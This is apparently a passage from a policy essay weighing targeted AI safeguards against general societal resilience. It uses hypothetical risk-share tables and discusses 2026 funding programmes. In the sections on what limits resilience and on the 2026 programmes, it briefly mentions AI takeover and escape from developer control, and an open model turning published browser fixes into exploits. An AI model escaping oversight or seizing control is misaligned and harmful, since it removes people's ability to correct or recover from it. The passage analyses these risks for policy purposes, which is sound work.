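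In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives restrictions a supporting role. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. On this view, a filter that holds for only a few months is still worthwhile if defenders use that time. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

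### The case for rules aimed at named risks

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the law should concentrate on a short list of risks. He thinks detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that the hacking ability of Mythos Preview has changed that. He proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models for the four risks that Anthropic wants governments to cover: biological risks, cyber risks, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

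Letting a government block models only for the risks on the short list would make that power harder to abuse, whether or not those risks are the largest. A government that could block a model for any reason might use the power against companies it disliked, and Amodei wants protections against political favouritism. Someone worried about AI-enabled coups could therefore support a narrow list even though it omits coups.

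Targeted safeguards are also attractive where defence is weak. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. *Small models, big threats* (2026) suggests that using AI to design and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population. If infections double every five days, a response that starts a month late faces 64 times as many cases. Under those conditions, even an unreliable way to prevent the release is very valuable.

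Amodei also gives one of the best arguments against fixed lists. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own policy, he warns that unimportant requirements can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He adds that a company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. His argument supports targeted safeguards only if someone keeps reviewing which risks they target.

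In the same essay, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons respond to courts and legislatures instead of blindly following orders, and that the United States ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Both are targeted safeguards against the seizure of power, which is outside the four areas. So a government that thinks the usual domains account for only half of the risk can spend some of its remaining money on specific safeguards against the largest hazards the lists omit, rather than all of it on general resilience.

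### What limits resilience

The 15% used for resilience above is an average across hazards, and the values for individual hazards could differ widely. This table shows one hypothetical set of values that averages 15%.

| Hazard | Share of risk | Cut from resilience | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 40% | 20% | 8 |
| Loss of control | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 10% | 30% | 3 |
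| Everything else | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Total | 100% | | 15 |

If loss of control made up 70% of the risk and the other shares shrank in proportion, the same resilience measures would remove only about 6%. Resilience depends on recovery, which a permanent loss of control rules out. Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument about adaptation buffers because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against companies. That could work against a badly chosen automated executive, but not after a takeover, when the agencies would no longer have the power to remove anything.

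People who expect a takeover soon therefore have good reason to prefer alignment work and limits on development. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's view that advanced AI will spread slowly through society and that people can control it safely without aligning it. The objection about slow spread matters less for misuse, because Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt a tool.

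Preparing in time is difficult even for recoverable harms. Anthropic says the most important investments, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, "take years to build", while open models are only months behind the frontier. A government that starts building only when a dangerous capability appears will finish long after open models have it. It therefore has to act on forecasts, which have often been wrong about both AI progress and its effects in the laboratory. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a "narrow window" in which societies can still prepare while the threats from open models are fairly limited.

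Resilience also needs many organizations to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this is a weakness in the United States, where legislators would have to provide money and agencies would have to coordinate, whereas the president can restrict a few companies with much less help. If a resilience programme would remove 15% of the risk but has only a one in three chance of completion, its expected benefit is 5%. A targeted rule that removes 10% and is certain to take effect would be better. (Restrictions can fail politically too, so the same discount applies to them.)

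Successful defensive work can briefly help attackers. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Patching still makes software safer in the end, but defenders now have less time to install a fix everywhere after publishing it.

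### Pandemic preparedness, patching and the 2026 programmes

Many targeted measures also build resilience. A vaccine stockpile helps society recover from a disaster, but it works only against disease. Software patching also builds resilience in a single domain. Whether a measure covers one domain or many is a separate question from whether it acts on the AI system or on the society around it.

| | One domain | Many hazards |
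|---|---|---|
| Acts on the AI system | Filter on questions about pathogens | Alignment training, monitoring, security for model weights |
| Acts on society | DNA screening, vaccines, software patching | Emergency planning, incident reporting, agencies that can respond to new problems |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists resilience measures that each address a particular kind of harm: DNA screening for biological risks, incident response plans for cyberattacks, media literacy for false content, and human oversight for unreliable or uncontrolled systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also sets most of its resilience goals by domain, but it adds the general goal of helping institutions recover from disruption.

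Whether a measure is labelled targeted or general can change the result of the break-even comparison. In the table of unequal cuts, 11 of the 15 points that resilience removes come from biology and cyberattack. If vaccines and patches account for those 11 points, someone could reasonably count them as targeted, leaving general resilience with four, even though the money and the measures would be the same.

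Within a domain, broader measures protect better against surprises. A smallpox vaccine works against one virus and its close relatives, while respirators and cleaner indoor air work against almost any airborne pathogen, including new ones. If biological risks dominate but specialists cannot predict which pathogen an attacker will choose, defenses that cover many pathogens may be the best investment, though they give no protection against non-biological risks such as a coup.

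The largest programmes announced in 2026 concentrate on this middle ground. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" in June. Three of the programme's four areas are biology, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, which closely match the usual three domains. The fourth is AI's effect on young people. In biology, the foundation prefers measures that work against any pathogen. It expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the coming years, but Zaremba doesn't say how much will go to each.

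Anthropic's recommendations to governments have a similar balance. In its framework, the company asks for disease surveillance, respirators for essential workers, a reserve of spare control equipment for electricity and water companies, and enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. For loss of control, it offers only early ideas, such as ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, and calls the agenda "less mature". The UK AI Security Institute looks further beyond the usual list of risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the institute's societal resilience programme studies how AI is used in practice, including whether autonomous agents could destabilize financial markets.

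Climate policy is roughly comparable, because governments also choose between preventing a problem and coping with it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. An equivalent figure for AI would depend heavily on definitions. The OpenAI Foundation labels all of its $130 million as resilience funding, but most of the areas it covers would count as targeted if that meant money intended for a single domain.
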